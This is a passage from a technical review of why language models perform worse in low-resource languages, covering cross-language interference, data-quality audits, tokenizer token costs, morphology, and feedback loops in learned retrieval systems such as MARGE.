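Two other studies found larger losses from mixing languages, under less favourable conditions than those in *ATLAS*. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained very small two-layer models on every pair among 83 languages, with a million sentences per language, and compared each model's error with that of a model trained on one language alone. Adding a second language increased the error in every case except one. Bosnian improved slightly when they added Croatian, which is nearly the same language.

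As in *ATLAS*, the effects were often one-sided. Welsh, for example, did little harm to other languages but was harmed considerably by them. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other. Alastruey and colleagues found no such benefit from a shared language family, although *ATLAS* did. Low-resource languages were harmed more and did more harm to their partners, even though every language had the same number of sentences. The researchers suspect that the text in those languages was of poorer quality.

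The losses probably overstate interference. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a two-language model presumably spent only about half of them on each language. Some of the extra error would then come from less training on each language. The *ATLAS* score corrects for this by doubling the number of tokens.

Alastruey and colleagues also tested 24-layer models on sorting requests by what the user wanted. A Greek-only model got 45.8% right. Adding one low-interference language lowered accuracy to 42.7% on average, and adding one high-interference language lowered it to 40.2%. With four extra languages, accuracy was about 36% whichever group the languages came from. The number of languages mattered much more than which ones were chosen, which fits the idea that languages compete for limited model capacity and training time.

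In *MGhana-ST*, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied speech translation into English from four Ghanaian languages or varieties, using only 12.8 hours of training audio. They compared a separate model for each with one model for all four. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Training audio (hours) | Separate model | Joint model |
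|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 6.21 | 18.79 | 18.85 |
| Ga | 2.48 | 35.25 | 35.76 |
| Ewe | 2.47 | 15.48 | 8.49 |
| Fante | 1.62 | 47.61 | 42.50 |

Joint training nearly halved the Ewe score and lowered the Fante score by five points. The small gains in Twi and Ga were well within the variation between repeated runs. Fante's loss is surprising because it is closely related to Twi, and a model trained only on Twi could translate a good deal of Fante. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that more of the joint model's capacity went to the languages with more audio, but they didn't test this directly. The Ewe recordings also came from a different collection, with longer utterances about other subjects, so the language itself may not be the cause of Ewe's drop.

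Their study also gives a reason to distrust small reported gains from multilingual training. In an earlier version, they trained each model once and found improvements in three of the four languages. All three disappeared when they repeated the training with three random starting points.

### How much of the text is usable

Counts of tokens or sentences can badly overstate how much text a language has. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five large public datasets. The volunteers found fewer than half the sentences usable in 87 collections, and no correct sentences in 15. Much of the "Shona" in mC4, the dataset behind Google's mT5, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi. The audit concentrated on the smallest collections, so these proportions don't describe the datasets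 as a whole.

Overall averages hide the poor text in smaller languages. In an audit of mC4, 72% of sentences were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by how common they are in the dataset, because English and a few other large languages dominate. A developer who checks a random sample of the dataset will mostly see good English, Russian and Spanish.

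Text quality helps to explain how well models perform. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of a system that translated into English and was trained partly on two of the audited datasets. The scores correlated at 0.66 with the amount of text and at 0.44 with the share of correct sentences. They correlated at 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the amount of correct text. With so few languages, the improvement over 0.66 is uncertain, but the scarcity explanation would predict it if only usable text counts.

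The problem persists in newer datasets. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applied the same method to Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and Switzerland. One dataset lists 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, but 99% of the sampled pairs were unusable. In HPLT 3.0, a recent web collection, only 12% of the sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In CulturaX, another collection, 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written, templated Wikipedia entries about towns and transport stops.

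Most of these collections rely on language identification software, which guesses the language of a piece of text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label web text in 109 languages and used it to test eight such programs. They concluded that the task is "far from solved" and that existing tests overstate accuracy on web text for many languages. For many low-resource languages, most of the text available for training these programs is religious, so the programs are poorly suited to forums, adverts and news.

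Stricter filtering can also throw away good text. When Kreutzer and colleagues cleaned one dataset with a stronger language identifier, the share of correct Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter removed half of the genuine Lingala sentences. Text is therefore scarce partly because existing text isn't recognised.

### Similar amounts of text, different scores

Even so, the amount of text doesn't fully predict which languages a model handles well. XLM-R's training data included 278 gigabytes of Russian and 57.5 gigabytes of Bulgarian, a related language that also uses Cyrillic. Conneau and colleagues sampled the data in a way that narrowed Russian's lead in training but didn't reverse it. If scarcity alone explained the gap, XLM-R should have done better in Russian, but it scored 81.2% in Russian and 84.0% in Bulgarian on the sentence-judging test. This single comparison doesn't refute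 the scarcity explanation, because training on Russian may have improved the model's Bulgarian more than training on Bulgarian improved its Russian, or the translated Bulgarian test may have been easier.

Experiments that give every language the same amount of text are a better test, and they still show differences. Chang and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of tokens, and performance improved at noticeably different rates across languages. Alastruey and colleagues gave each language a million sentences and the same small model, and Northern Kurdish, Japanese and Chinese had unusually high error. Scarcity might explain the result for Kurdish, whose text could be of poor quality, but Japanese and Chinese are among the languages with the most text in the world.

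Alastruey and colleagues mention three possible causes: the quality of the text, how well the tokenizer covers each language, and the number of tokens it produces. They had equalised the number of sentences but not tokens. Unequal token counts also complicate the comparison of errors, because a model may predict short pieces of words more accurately than whole words, regardless of how well it has learned the language.

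## The view that tokenizers and other design choices cause the gap

Shani and colleagues argue that few languages are inherently hard for a model to learn. In a January 2026 survey, they attribute most of the gap to how developers split text into tokens, how computers store each script, how much of each language is in the training data and how many languages share the model's parameters. They find that gaps often shrink when researchers make segmentation, encoding and exposure equal across languages.

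Exposure overlaps with the scarcity explanation, because a developer can choose how heavily to weight Hindi but not how much Hindi text exists. The survey therefore provides stronger evidence against inherent difficulty as a cause of the gap than for the claim that design matters more than scarcity. Shani and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from standard test sets, which may underrepresent the languages with the least text.

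### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text:

1. Start with the 256 possible bytes as the only tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in the sample.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

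If the sample is mostly English, "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" soon after, and common English words quickly become single tokens. Santali, an Indian language, has its own script, Ol Chiki, in which each character takes three bytes, so the method must merge bytes just to form one letter. If the sample contains little Santali, those byte pairs may never be frequent enough to enter the vocabulary, and Santali words stay in fragments. Developers set the tokenizer before pretraining, so users can't correct this later.

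Scarce training text does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) built about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, and found that token counts varied widely even with equal amounts of training text and equal vocabulary sizes. For seven of the worst-affected languages, training the tokenizers on translations of English text lowered the counts by only about 1%. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language narrowed the differences much more. Spacing also mattered, because most tokenizers can't join pieces across a space and some languages use more spaces than others to express the same thing.

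### One sentence in two scripts

In Marathi, "I am going to the market today" is मी आज बाजारात जात आहे. The English has 24 letters and six spaces, at one byte each. The Marathi has 17 characters and four spaces, but each character takes three bytes. The table shows how many copies of each sentence would fit in a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens.

| | English | Marathi, GPT-4o's tokenizer | Marathi, GPT-4's tokenizer |
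|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Tokens | 7 | 6 | About 20 |
| Copies in the window | 18,286 | 21,333 | About 6,400 |

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) report the count of six in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They also found that GPT-4's older tokenizer uses about one token per character in this script. The Marathi takes nearly twice as many bytes as the English with either tokenizer, but GPT-4o's has learned enough common Marathi words to offset the difference.

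Short everyday sentences are unusually favourable, though. Arimbur and colleagues also measured 2,009 professionally translated sentences, which averaged 26 tokens in English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5. The table shows how many tokens each language needed relative to English, and how many of these sentences would fit in the same window.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B | Sentences in the window, GPT-4o |
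|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4,900 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 3,100 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 2,900 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 2,700 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 980 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 360 |

Odia and Bengali are related languages whose scripts both use three bytes per character, but GPT-4o's tokenizer needs almost three times as many tokens for Odia. The difference nearly disappears with Sarvam's tokenizer, so most of Odia's penalty comes from the vocabulary rather than the language. Santali fared slightly worse with GPT-4o's tokenizer than with GPT-4's, even though the newer vocabulary is twice as large. A Latin script doesn't guarantee low token counts either, since Mizo uses one and needed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokenizer tested.

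English doesn't always need the fewest tokens. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared token counts across 31 languages using articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the tokenizer of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, Chinese needed 16% fewer tokens than English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Swahili needed 1.42 times as many tokens as English, Yoruba 3.14 times and Amharic 6.76 times.

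These comparisons hold the content fixed, whereas fertility (tokens per word) can mislead when words in one language carry more meaning than words in another. Arnett and colleagues cite a word of Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, that means "they wanted to catch a walrus". A tokenizer could split it into six pieces and still use no more tokens than it would for the six-word English translation. This may be one reason fertility had no clear average effect on scores in *DEPART*.

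### What the extra tokens cost

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, credits two 2023 papers with establishing that tokenizers put some languages at a disadvantage. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies usually charge for models by the token, and Ahia and colleagues showed, across 22 languages, that speakers of languages that need more tokens paid more for the same service and ran out of context sooner.

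Newer tokenizers have reduced the penalty for many languages without removing it. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o. At November 2026 prices, the bill was about $600 in English, $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia. The estimate assumes that customer chats have the same token ratios as the translated sentences. The choice of model can affect the bill more than the language does, since the English service costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B.

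Replies also take longer in languages that need more tokens, because a model generates text one token at a time. According to Somide, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic with GPT-5's tokenizer. The difference in content is somewhat smaller if Amharic words carry more meaning than English ones. Either way, an Amharic user can include far less background material with a question, even if the model handles Amharic perfectly.

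### Why equal token budgets are unequal exposure

The same arithmetic applies to training. If a language needs P times as many tokens as English for the same content, then

content seen = tokens read / P

measured in English tokens. Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o's tokenizer and gives English and Odia a billion tokens each. The Odia text contains only as much content as 200 million tokens of English. The training mixture looks balanced, but the model has read five times as much in English.

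Counting bytes instead has a similar problem. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes needed to express some content in that language, divided by the number needed in English. For the Marathi sentence above, it is 55/30, or about 1.8. Some languages have premiums of up to 5, so a gigabyte of text in one of them holds about as much content as 200 megabytes of English. Models that read raw bytes avoid the tokenizer's vocabulary, but their input is still longer in languages with high byte premiums.

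A developer can correct for this by multiplying each language's share by its byte premium, if enough text exists. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tried to train single-language models on as much content as an English model gets from seven billion tokens. Their web dataset had about 24% of the Urdu they needed, so they repeated it three or four times. It had less than 5% of the Amharic, and they didn't train the larger Amharic model. An inefficient encoding makes a shortage of text worse because the language needs more bytes for the same content.

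### Whether extra tokens make a model worse

Extra tokens raise costs, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. A model performs more computation on a passage that is split into more tokens, which could offset some of the harm.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed 159 models, including 14 that differed only in their tokenizers. Within each of five languages, the best and worst of those 14 differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points on average across tests, so the choice of tokenizer matters. But none of the 29 tokenizer measures they tried, including several of how compactly a tokenizer encodes text, consistently predicted which models would do better across languages, tasks and groups of models. The 14 models covered English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Farsi, so they provide little evidence about the effect in languages with scarce text.

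In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 54 different tokenizers on a mixture of 31 languages, then measured how well each model predicted text. Changing the tokenizer measurably affected prediction in every language, and the effect tended to be larger in languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52). For each of the 31 languages, prediction was worse when the tokenizer's training sample left that language out.

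This supports the view that design choices harm low-resource languages most. However, giving those languages a larger share of the tokenizer's sample didn't reliably help the model learn them. When Meister and colleagues weighted all languages equally, or gave the most weight to the languages with the least text, prediction in the lower-resource languages got worse. The harm was greater when the model's training repeated text.

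The language of a text accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the prediction scores, leaving very little for the tokenizer. Tokenizers may still contribute more to the gap than this suggests, because the 99.4% mixes differences in performance with differences in encoding. The scores measured error per byte, and a script with three-byte characters spreads the same information over more bytes. Its error per byte can therefore differ from that of English even when a model predicts the two equally well.

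### Whether some languages are harder to learn

The main argument that some languages are inherently harder to model concerns morphology, the way a language builds words. Turkish expresses "in our houses" as one word, *evlerimizde*, by adding separate endings for "plural", "our" and "in" to *ev*, "house". Linguists call languages that chain endings this way agglutinative. Fusional languages, such as Spanish, tend to combine several grammatical meanings in one ending. Agglutinative languages have many word forms, most of them rare, so a model's training data may contain too few examples of each.

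In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) compared models trained and tested on the same content in different languages. They measured total prediction error per sentence to avoid favoring languages with shorter words or characters. Models did worse in highly inflected languages, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers removed the inflections. They noted that the endings might carry extra information, in which case even a perfect model would have higher error on those sentences. Gerz and colleagues (2018) tested 50 languages and found that models did worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones.

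Later studies only partly supported the earlier finding. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 69 languages using Bible translations and did not reproduce the effect of morphology. *Morphology Matters* (Park, Steimel and colleagues, 2020) did find an effect across 92 languages when words were split with byte-pair encoding. The effect was weaker with methods designed to split words into meaningful parts, which suggests that the tokenizer caused some of the difficulty.

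Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed the gap. When they controlled for the amount of training text, which Gerz and colleagues hadn't done, models still performed worse on agglutinative languages. The gap also appeared among 1,989 single-language models that Chang and colleagues had trained on matching numbers of tokens.

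Arnett and Bergen then tested three possible causes. One was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places, but their tokenizers split words at the measured boundary between word parts more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%). Another was that agglutinative text takes more tokens. It took 3.5% more, but token counts didn't predict performance.

The third was that equal numbers of tokens had held unequal amounts of content. Arnett and Bergen tested this with single-language models, covering about 150 languages, whose training text had been scaled by byte premium. They measured perplexity, where a score of 100 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averaged 143.62 in agglutinative languages and 132.63 in fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).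 They concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology and that differences in performance come from the amount of training data. That conclusion supports the scarcity explanation at least as much as the design one.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A gap of 11 points remained, and a result that narrowly misses significance doesn't rule out an effect. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, point out that the scaled models also differed from the earlier ones in their languages, vocabulary sizes and training text, any of which could have narrowed the gap.

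They also object to comparing perplexity between languages. Suppose a Spanish model gives a question about playing chess a perplexity of 20. An English model might give "Do you know how to play chess?" a perplexity of 22 and "Can you play chess?" 18. Both are valid translations, but Spanish looks easier than English when compared with the first and harder when compared with the second.

Poelman and colleagues suggest that agglutinative languages might be harder because a model has more possible tokens to choose between when it builds a word. In a collection of European Parliament proceedings, they found that each token appeared next to an average of 2.1 different tokens within words in English and 7.1 in Finnish. They didn't train models to check whether this leads to worse performance. The studies so far show that unequal data and poor segmentation exaggerate the effect of morphology, but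 not that they explain all of it.

### Processing other languages through English

Developers' choices may also affect how a model works internally. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to study Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data was 89% English. The method applies the model's final output step to the activity in an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce at that point. When Llama 2 translated from French into Chinese, English words appeared in its middle layers before the Chinese ones.

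The pattern depends on the training mixture. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), Japanese-focused models tend to pass through Japanese instead, and researchers have found concepts shared across languages inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

How much English researchers find inside a model also depends on how they measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a method that checks which language's typical activity a model's internal state most resembles. On the same questions, the second method found much less English and more of the question's language. The signs of English were also weaker in models with more multilingual training. English does seem to have a special place in models trained mostly on it, but these results show that it is too simple to say such models "think in English".

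This could disadvantage languages that a model maps poorly onto its English-like representations. *DEPART* found that similarity to English predicted higher scores, although more training text could explain both the similarity and the scores. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that high-resource languages are indeed closer to English inside one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. An English-heavy training mixture is a design choice, but it also results when developers use the text that is easiest to find.

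### An experiment that would separate design from scarcity

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to start from conditions that are as equal as possible and then bring back one inequality at a time:

1. Collect the same large body of content in every language.
2. Fit a separate tokenizer to each language, with a vocabulary size that makes the token counts roughly equal.
3. Train a separate model for each language, with the same capacity and number of training steps.
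4. Test every model on the same new content, using total error per passage and accuracy on a parallel benchmark.
5. Repeat the training with each language cut to its real share of text, and separately with an ordinary shared tokenizer.

A gap that remained under equal conditions would point to inherent difficulty or to flaws in the translations. Scarcity would be the larger cause if the gap grew mainly when the researchers cut the amount of text, while growth mainly after the switch to the shared tokenizer would favour the design explanation. Making both changes together would show whether a poor tokenizer does more harm when text is scarce. The researchers could then train models on several languages at once to test the effect of sharing parameters.

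Comparing tokenizers that split the same text into equal numbers of tokens would solve a problem that affects most tokenizer studies. *TokSuite* (2025), which introduced the 14 models that Lopardo and colleagues reanalysed, trained every model on the same number of tokens, so models with more compact tokenizers were trained on more text. Equal capacity is harder to arrange because every token in the vocabulary needs its own parameters. Differences in vocabulary size alone made the *TokSuite* models range from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters. Researchers could at least keep the rest of each model the same size.

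The main obstacle is the shortage of matching text across languages. The European Parliament collection that Poelman and colleagues used has about 211,000 matching lines but covers only 21 languages, all European, and the usual translated test set has only about 2,000 sentences. For now, researchers mostly use ordinary text and scale it by byte premium, as *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) does for 18 languages.

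Poelman and colleagues suggest a test of that correction that requires less compute. Researchers would train two models in the same language with the same tokenizer, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. Comparing such pairs across many languages would show how much the extra text helps, without comparing perplexity between languages.

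## The view that training makes the gap reinforce itself: learned retrieval

The idea of a feedback loop in multilingual pretraining goes back to *Pre-training via Paraphrasing*. Its model, MARGE, has 963 million parameters and trained on text in 26 languages. MARGE's relevance model chooses which documents to train on together, and it learns from how well the rest of the model can use them.

### How MARGE pairs and reconstructs documents

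MARGE reconstructs a target document from related ones, called evidence documents. Each document is a piece of text of up to 512 tokens. Training has four steps.

1. **Scoring.** The relevance model turns every document into a vector, g. The relevance of evidence document z to target x is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

f(x, z) = g(x) · g(z) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

2. **Attention.** The decoder, the part of the model that writes the reconstruction, divides its attention among the tokens of all the evidence documents z_1 … z_M in the batch:

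attention = softmax(Q(x) · K(z_j) + β f(x, z_j))

Q(x) and K(z_j) are vectors for the tokens in the target and the evidence, and their product measures how well the tokens match. β is a learned number that sets how much the relevance score counts. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, so raising one document's score reduces the attention given to the others.

3. **Learning.** Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is low when the model gives the real target text a high probability:

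L = −Σ log p(x_i | z_1 … z_M, f(x_i, z_1) … f(x_i, z_M))

This formula includes the scores f, so the same loss trains the relevance model. Training raises a document's score if more attention to that document would have made the target more probable.

4. **Pairing.** Every 10,000 updates, the current relevance model rescores the documents within groups. A group of news documents covers a single date, and a Wikipedia group keeps all the language versions of an article together. The system keeps the k highest-scoring pairs in each group and builds the next batches from them.

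MARGE can learn from a random starting point because the same encoder produces both vectors, so documents that share many words get similar vectors even before training. This probably favours languages that share a script and many names with others. Thai and Telugu each have a script that no other language in MARGE's training text uses, so they may have had fewer matches before any feedback loop began.

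### A worked example with two evidence documents

Suppose the target is an English news report, and two evidence documents, one in Spanish and one in Bengali, cover the same event equally well. The model processes Spanish well but Bengali badly, so it gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 when it uses only the Spanish document and 0.1 when it uses only the Bengali one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall probability p be the average of the two, weighted by attention. MARGE mixes its documents inside the network, so this is only an approximation, but it is the actual rule in REALM, a related English-language system. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, show that each training step pushes the score of document j by an amount proportional to

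w_j × (p_j / p − 1)

where w_j is the document's weight and p_j is the probability of the correct word when the model uses only that document. The score rises only if the document works better than the weighted average.

If both documents start with a score of 0.5, each gets half the attention and p is 0.35. The push is +0.36 for the Spanish document, from 0.5 × (0.6/0.35 − 1), and −0.36 for the Bengali one. The table shows three steps, assuming β is 10 and each step changes a score by a tenth of the push.

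| | Spanish score | Bengali score | Attention to Spanish | Attention to Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| After step 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 67% | 33% |
| After step 2 | 0.561 | 0.439 | 77% | 23% |
| After step 3 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 83% | 17% |

The Bengali document contains the same information as the Spanish one, and its score falls only because the model reads Bengali badly. Lower attention also slows the model's progress in Bengali. In this simplified version, the training signal for reading the Bengali document is proportional to w/p, which drops from 1.43 to 0.33 over the three steps.

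The Bengali score could still recover. As long as the pair stays in training, the model gets some practice at reading Bengali, and the score would start to rise if that practice raised the Bengali probability above 0.6 before the score fell too far. Other Bengali documents could be affected too, because the relevance model uses the same parameters for all of them.

### The cut-off for weak pairs

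Between pairings, a low score only reduces the attention a document gets, but the next pairing can remove the document altogether. If the lowest-scoring pair kept in this group scores 0.45, the Bengali pair would be kept with its score after step 1 (0.464) but not with its score after step 2 (0.439). Once dropped, it provides no training for at least 10,000 updates. Other Bengali–English pairs with similar scores would be dropped too, so the model would have little chance to improve its Bengali reading before the next pairing.

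The cut-off applies to a whole group of documents, with no places reserved for each language. The thresholds left each target with an average of four links to documents in its own language and four to documents in other languages, so a Spanish target could have eight cross-language links and a Bengali target none.

MARGE does favour cross-language pairs when it fills a batch, giving a link between documents in different languages a weight of 100 and a link within one language a weight of 1. But it applies these weights after the cut-off, which has already removed the Bengali–English link and kept the Spanish–English one. The weighting therefore mostly helps languages that already match others well.

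If Bengali lost its links to other languages, MARGE could still train on it by pairing Bengali targets with Bengali evidence. Training would then amount to separate updates for each language, as in mBERT. Because of the loop, the model would no longer train directly on connecting Bengali with other languages, so Bengali would lose some cross-lingual transfer.

### MARGE's results by language

*Pre-training via Paraphrasing* includes a count of the links between languages on Wikipedia. For every language, the model most often retrieved documents in the same language. Many of the other links were between related or neighbouring languages, such as Bulgarian and Russian or Chinese and Japanese. For the Indo-Iranian languages (Bengali, Hindi and Urdu), Telugu and Thai, the model retrieved few documents in other languages.

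Performance was uneven too. In the Tatoeba test, a model must find a sentence's translation among many candidates. The table compares MARGE's accuracy with XLM-R's and lists the number of documents MARGE had in each language.

| | News documents | Wikipedia documents | MARGE | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16,990,991 | 2,111,406 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| Italian | 6,865,752 | 1,776,998 | 76.5 | 68.3 |
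| Hindi | 1,907,850 | 124,816 | 67.1 | 72.2 |
| Bulgarian | 496,023 | 297,989 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Finnish | 471,029 | 496,988 | 55.8 | 71.6 |
| Japanese | 458,675 | 1,311,915 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Bengali | 741 | 134,560 | 16.9 | 43.0 |

Bengali's score fits a self-reinforcing loop, but the scarcity of Bengali text could explain it just as well. English had 57 million news documents, about 77,000 times as many as Bengali, and MARGE trained on news for a million of its 1.1 million steps. Hindi also had few links to other languages, but it had about 2,600 times as many news documents as Bengali, and MARGE's Hindi score was only 5 points below XLM-R's. The comparison is also uneven because XLM-R learned from an estimated 2,394 gigabytes of text and MARGE from 206.

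The number of documents doesn't explain every score, though. Finnish, Bulgarian and Japanese had similar amounts of news, but MARGE was 16 points behind XLM-R in Finnish and about level with it in the other two. Finnish has no close relatives among MARGE's 26 languages, so MARGE may have matched Finnish documents poorly with those in other languages from the start. A feedback loop could have made the matching worse, but Finnish might also have scored badly without one, because it had less to gain from transfer.

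The paper suggests that the uneven performance "may be due to feedback loops". In the loop it describes, a model that can't translate between two languages "may" train the relevance model to rate documents in those languages as less relevant to each other. The paper also lists other possible reasons for the pattern of links, including how common the languages are, how closely they are related and whether they cover the same topics. No experiment in the paper separates these causes.

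The link counts also come from a single point in time. If the gap were reinforcing itself, Bengali's share of cross-language links should have fallen, or at least failed to recover, from one pairing to the next. MARGE went through roughly 110 pairings, and link counts from each one would have shown whether that happened.

### Experiments that would isolate the loop

To test for a loop, researchers would have to change how MARGE pairs documents, or how well it processes a language, while keeping its training text the same. The two explanations predict different results for such a test.

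| Change | If scarce text alone is the cause | If there is a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pairs at the start of training | Bengali stays about as far behind | Bengali falls less far behind |
| Reserve cross-language links for each language, then remove the quota | Bengali's links return to their old level | Bengali keeps more links than before |
| Teach the model some Bengali halfway through, using translated sentences | Later pairings use Bengali about as much as before | Later pairings use more Bengali, and scores keep rising |

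Fixing the pairs or freezing the relevance model would probably make the whole system worse. REALM searches an index of stored document vectors, which it normally refreshes about every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues refreshed it 30 times less often, the share of correct answers dropped from 38.2% to 28.7%. An overall drop in MARGE's scores would therefore be little evidence that learned retrieval reinforces the gap between languages, and researchers would need to check whether freezing the relevance model lowered scores more in Spanish than in Bengali.

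Such a test need not take long on a small scale. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) compares a frozen document encoder with one that keeps learning. Rebuilding an index of 68,000 passages took less than two minutes, and doing so every 100 steps improved every measure. The paper does not break down this comparison by language, but the same method would work for a multilingual collection.

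Quotas could cause a different problem by forcing the model to train on documents that don't match. Researchers could avoid this by drawing the reserved links from Wikipedia articles on the same subject. To see how much harm scarcity does, they could also cut the Spanish data to the same number of documents as Bengali. But scarcity could itself start a loop, so they would need to run that test once with frozen pairing and once with ordinary pairing.

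### Loops in other retrieval systems

Guu and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" that can occur even in a single language. If REALM's retriever starts out poor, it finds unrelated documents and the language model learns to ignore them. The retriever then gets no useful training signal and can't improve. They avoided this by first training the retriever on the simpler task of finding the document a sentence came from.

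The closest study to the third experiment in the table is *Integrating Unsupervised Data Generation into Self-Supervised Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Ruiter, Klakow and colleagues, 2021), which looks at small translation models that search for matching sentences in Wikipedia articles on the same topic. Each model compares sentences using its own internal vectors, trains on the pairs it accepts, and then searches again.

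With only 4,000 English and French articles, the basic model accepted roughly 4,000 sentence pairs on its first pass and fewer on each later one, and it learned almost nothing. Ruiter and colleagues then added training on rejected sentences, which the model translated itself, word by word if necessary. The number of accepted pairs fell to 2,000 on the second pass but then rose to 13,000. Both models used the same articles, so the supply of text can't explain the difference. The extra training improved the model's internal vectors, which let it find more usable sentences.

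This is good evidence of a feedback loop as defined earlier, though in a very small system. Even the improved model scored only about 3.5 BLEU, far too low to be useful. French has plenty of text, and the loop appeared only because Ruiter and colleagues had removed most of it. Scarcity was therefore enough to start the loop.

Results varied widely in other languages. Accepted pairs for Afrikaans, which is closely related to English, rose from 32,000 to 252,000 during training. The number for Burmese stayed flat, and Ruiter and colleagues concluded that the model never entered the cycle of improvement. Yoruba stayed at about 500 pairs with or without the added translations. But most of these languages had their own model, so the Burmese result doesn't show a language losing ground because a shared model favoured others.

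A retrieval loop can also help weak languages catch up. In *Cross-lingual Retrieval for Iterative Self-Supervised Training*, Tran, Tang and colleagues (2020) used mBART, a model pretrained on 25 languages, to find likely translations in web text. They trained a new version on those pairs, used it to search again, and did this three times. Accuracy on Tatoeba rose in all 16 languages they tested. German rose from 86.8% to 98.0% and Kazakh from 35.1% to 77.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 52 points to 20. Some narrowing was likely because German was already close to the maximum.

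Three features of this method could protect weak languages. It searches each pair of languages separately, so Kazakh doesn't compete with German for places. Each round starts again from the original mBART, so the model doesn't carry over bad habits from the previous round. And the method adjusts similarity scores for how close a sentence is to its neighbours in general:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / average similarity of x and y to their nearest neighbours

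In the worked example, the Spanish pair scored 0.561 and the Bengali pair 0.439 after two steps. If the neighbours' average similarity were 0.50 for the Spanish pair and 0.35 for the Bengali pair, the adjusted scores would be 1.12 and 1.25, and the Bengali pair would rank first. Tran and colleagues didn't test which of these features helped the weaker languages most.

CLASS, a later question-answering model, is closer to MARGE because its retriever learns from how much attention the answering part gives each passage. It updates the retrieved passages every 1,000 steps. In *Pre-training Cross-lingual Open Domain Question Answering with Large-scale Synthetic Supervision*, Jiang, Drummond and Cohn (2024) measured how often the top 100 passages contained the answer, with and without this joint training stage.

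| | Without joint stage | With joint stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the question's language | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Answer found in any language | 74.7% | 69.1% |

Joint training therefore seems to have moved the retriever towards the question's own language. Jiang and colleagues also found a possible reason. When the answer appeared only in English passages, the finished model often failed to use it and spread its attention more evenly across useful and useless passages. A retriever that learns from such attention gets only a weak training signal to find English evidence for a Telugu question.

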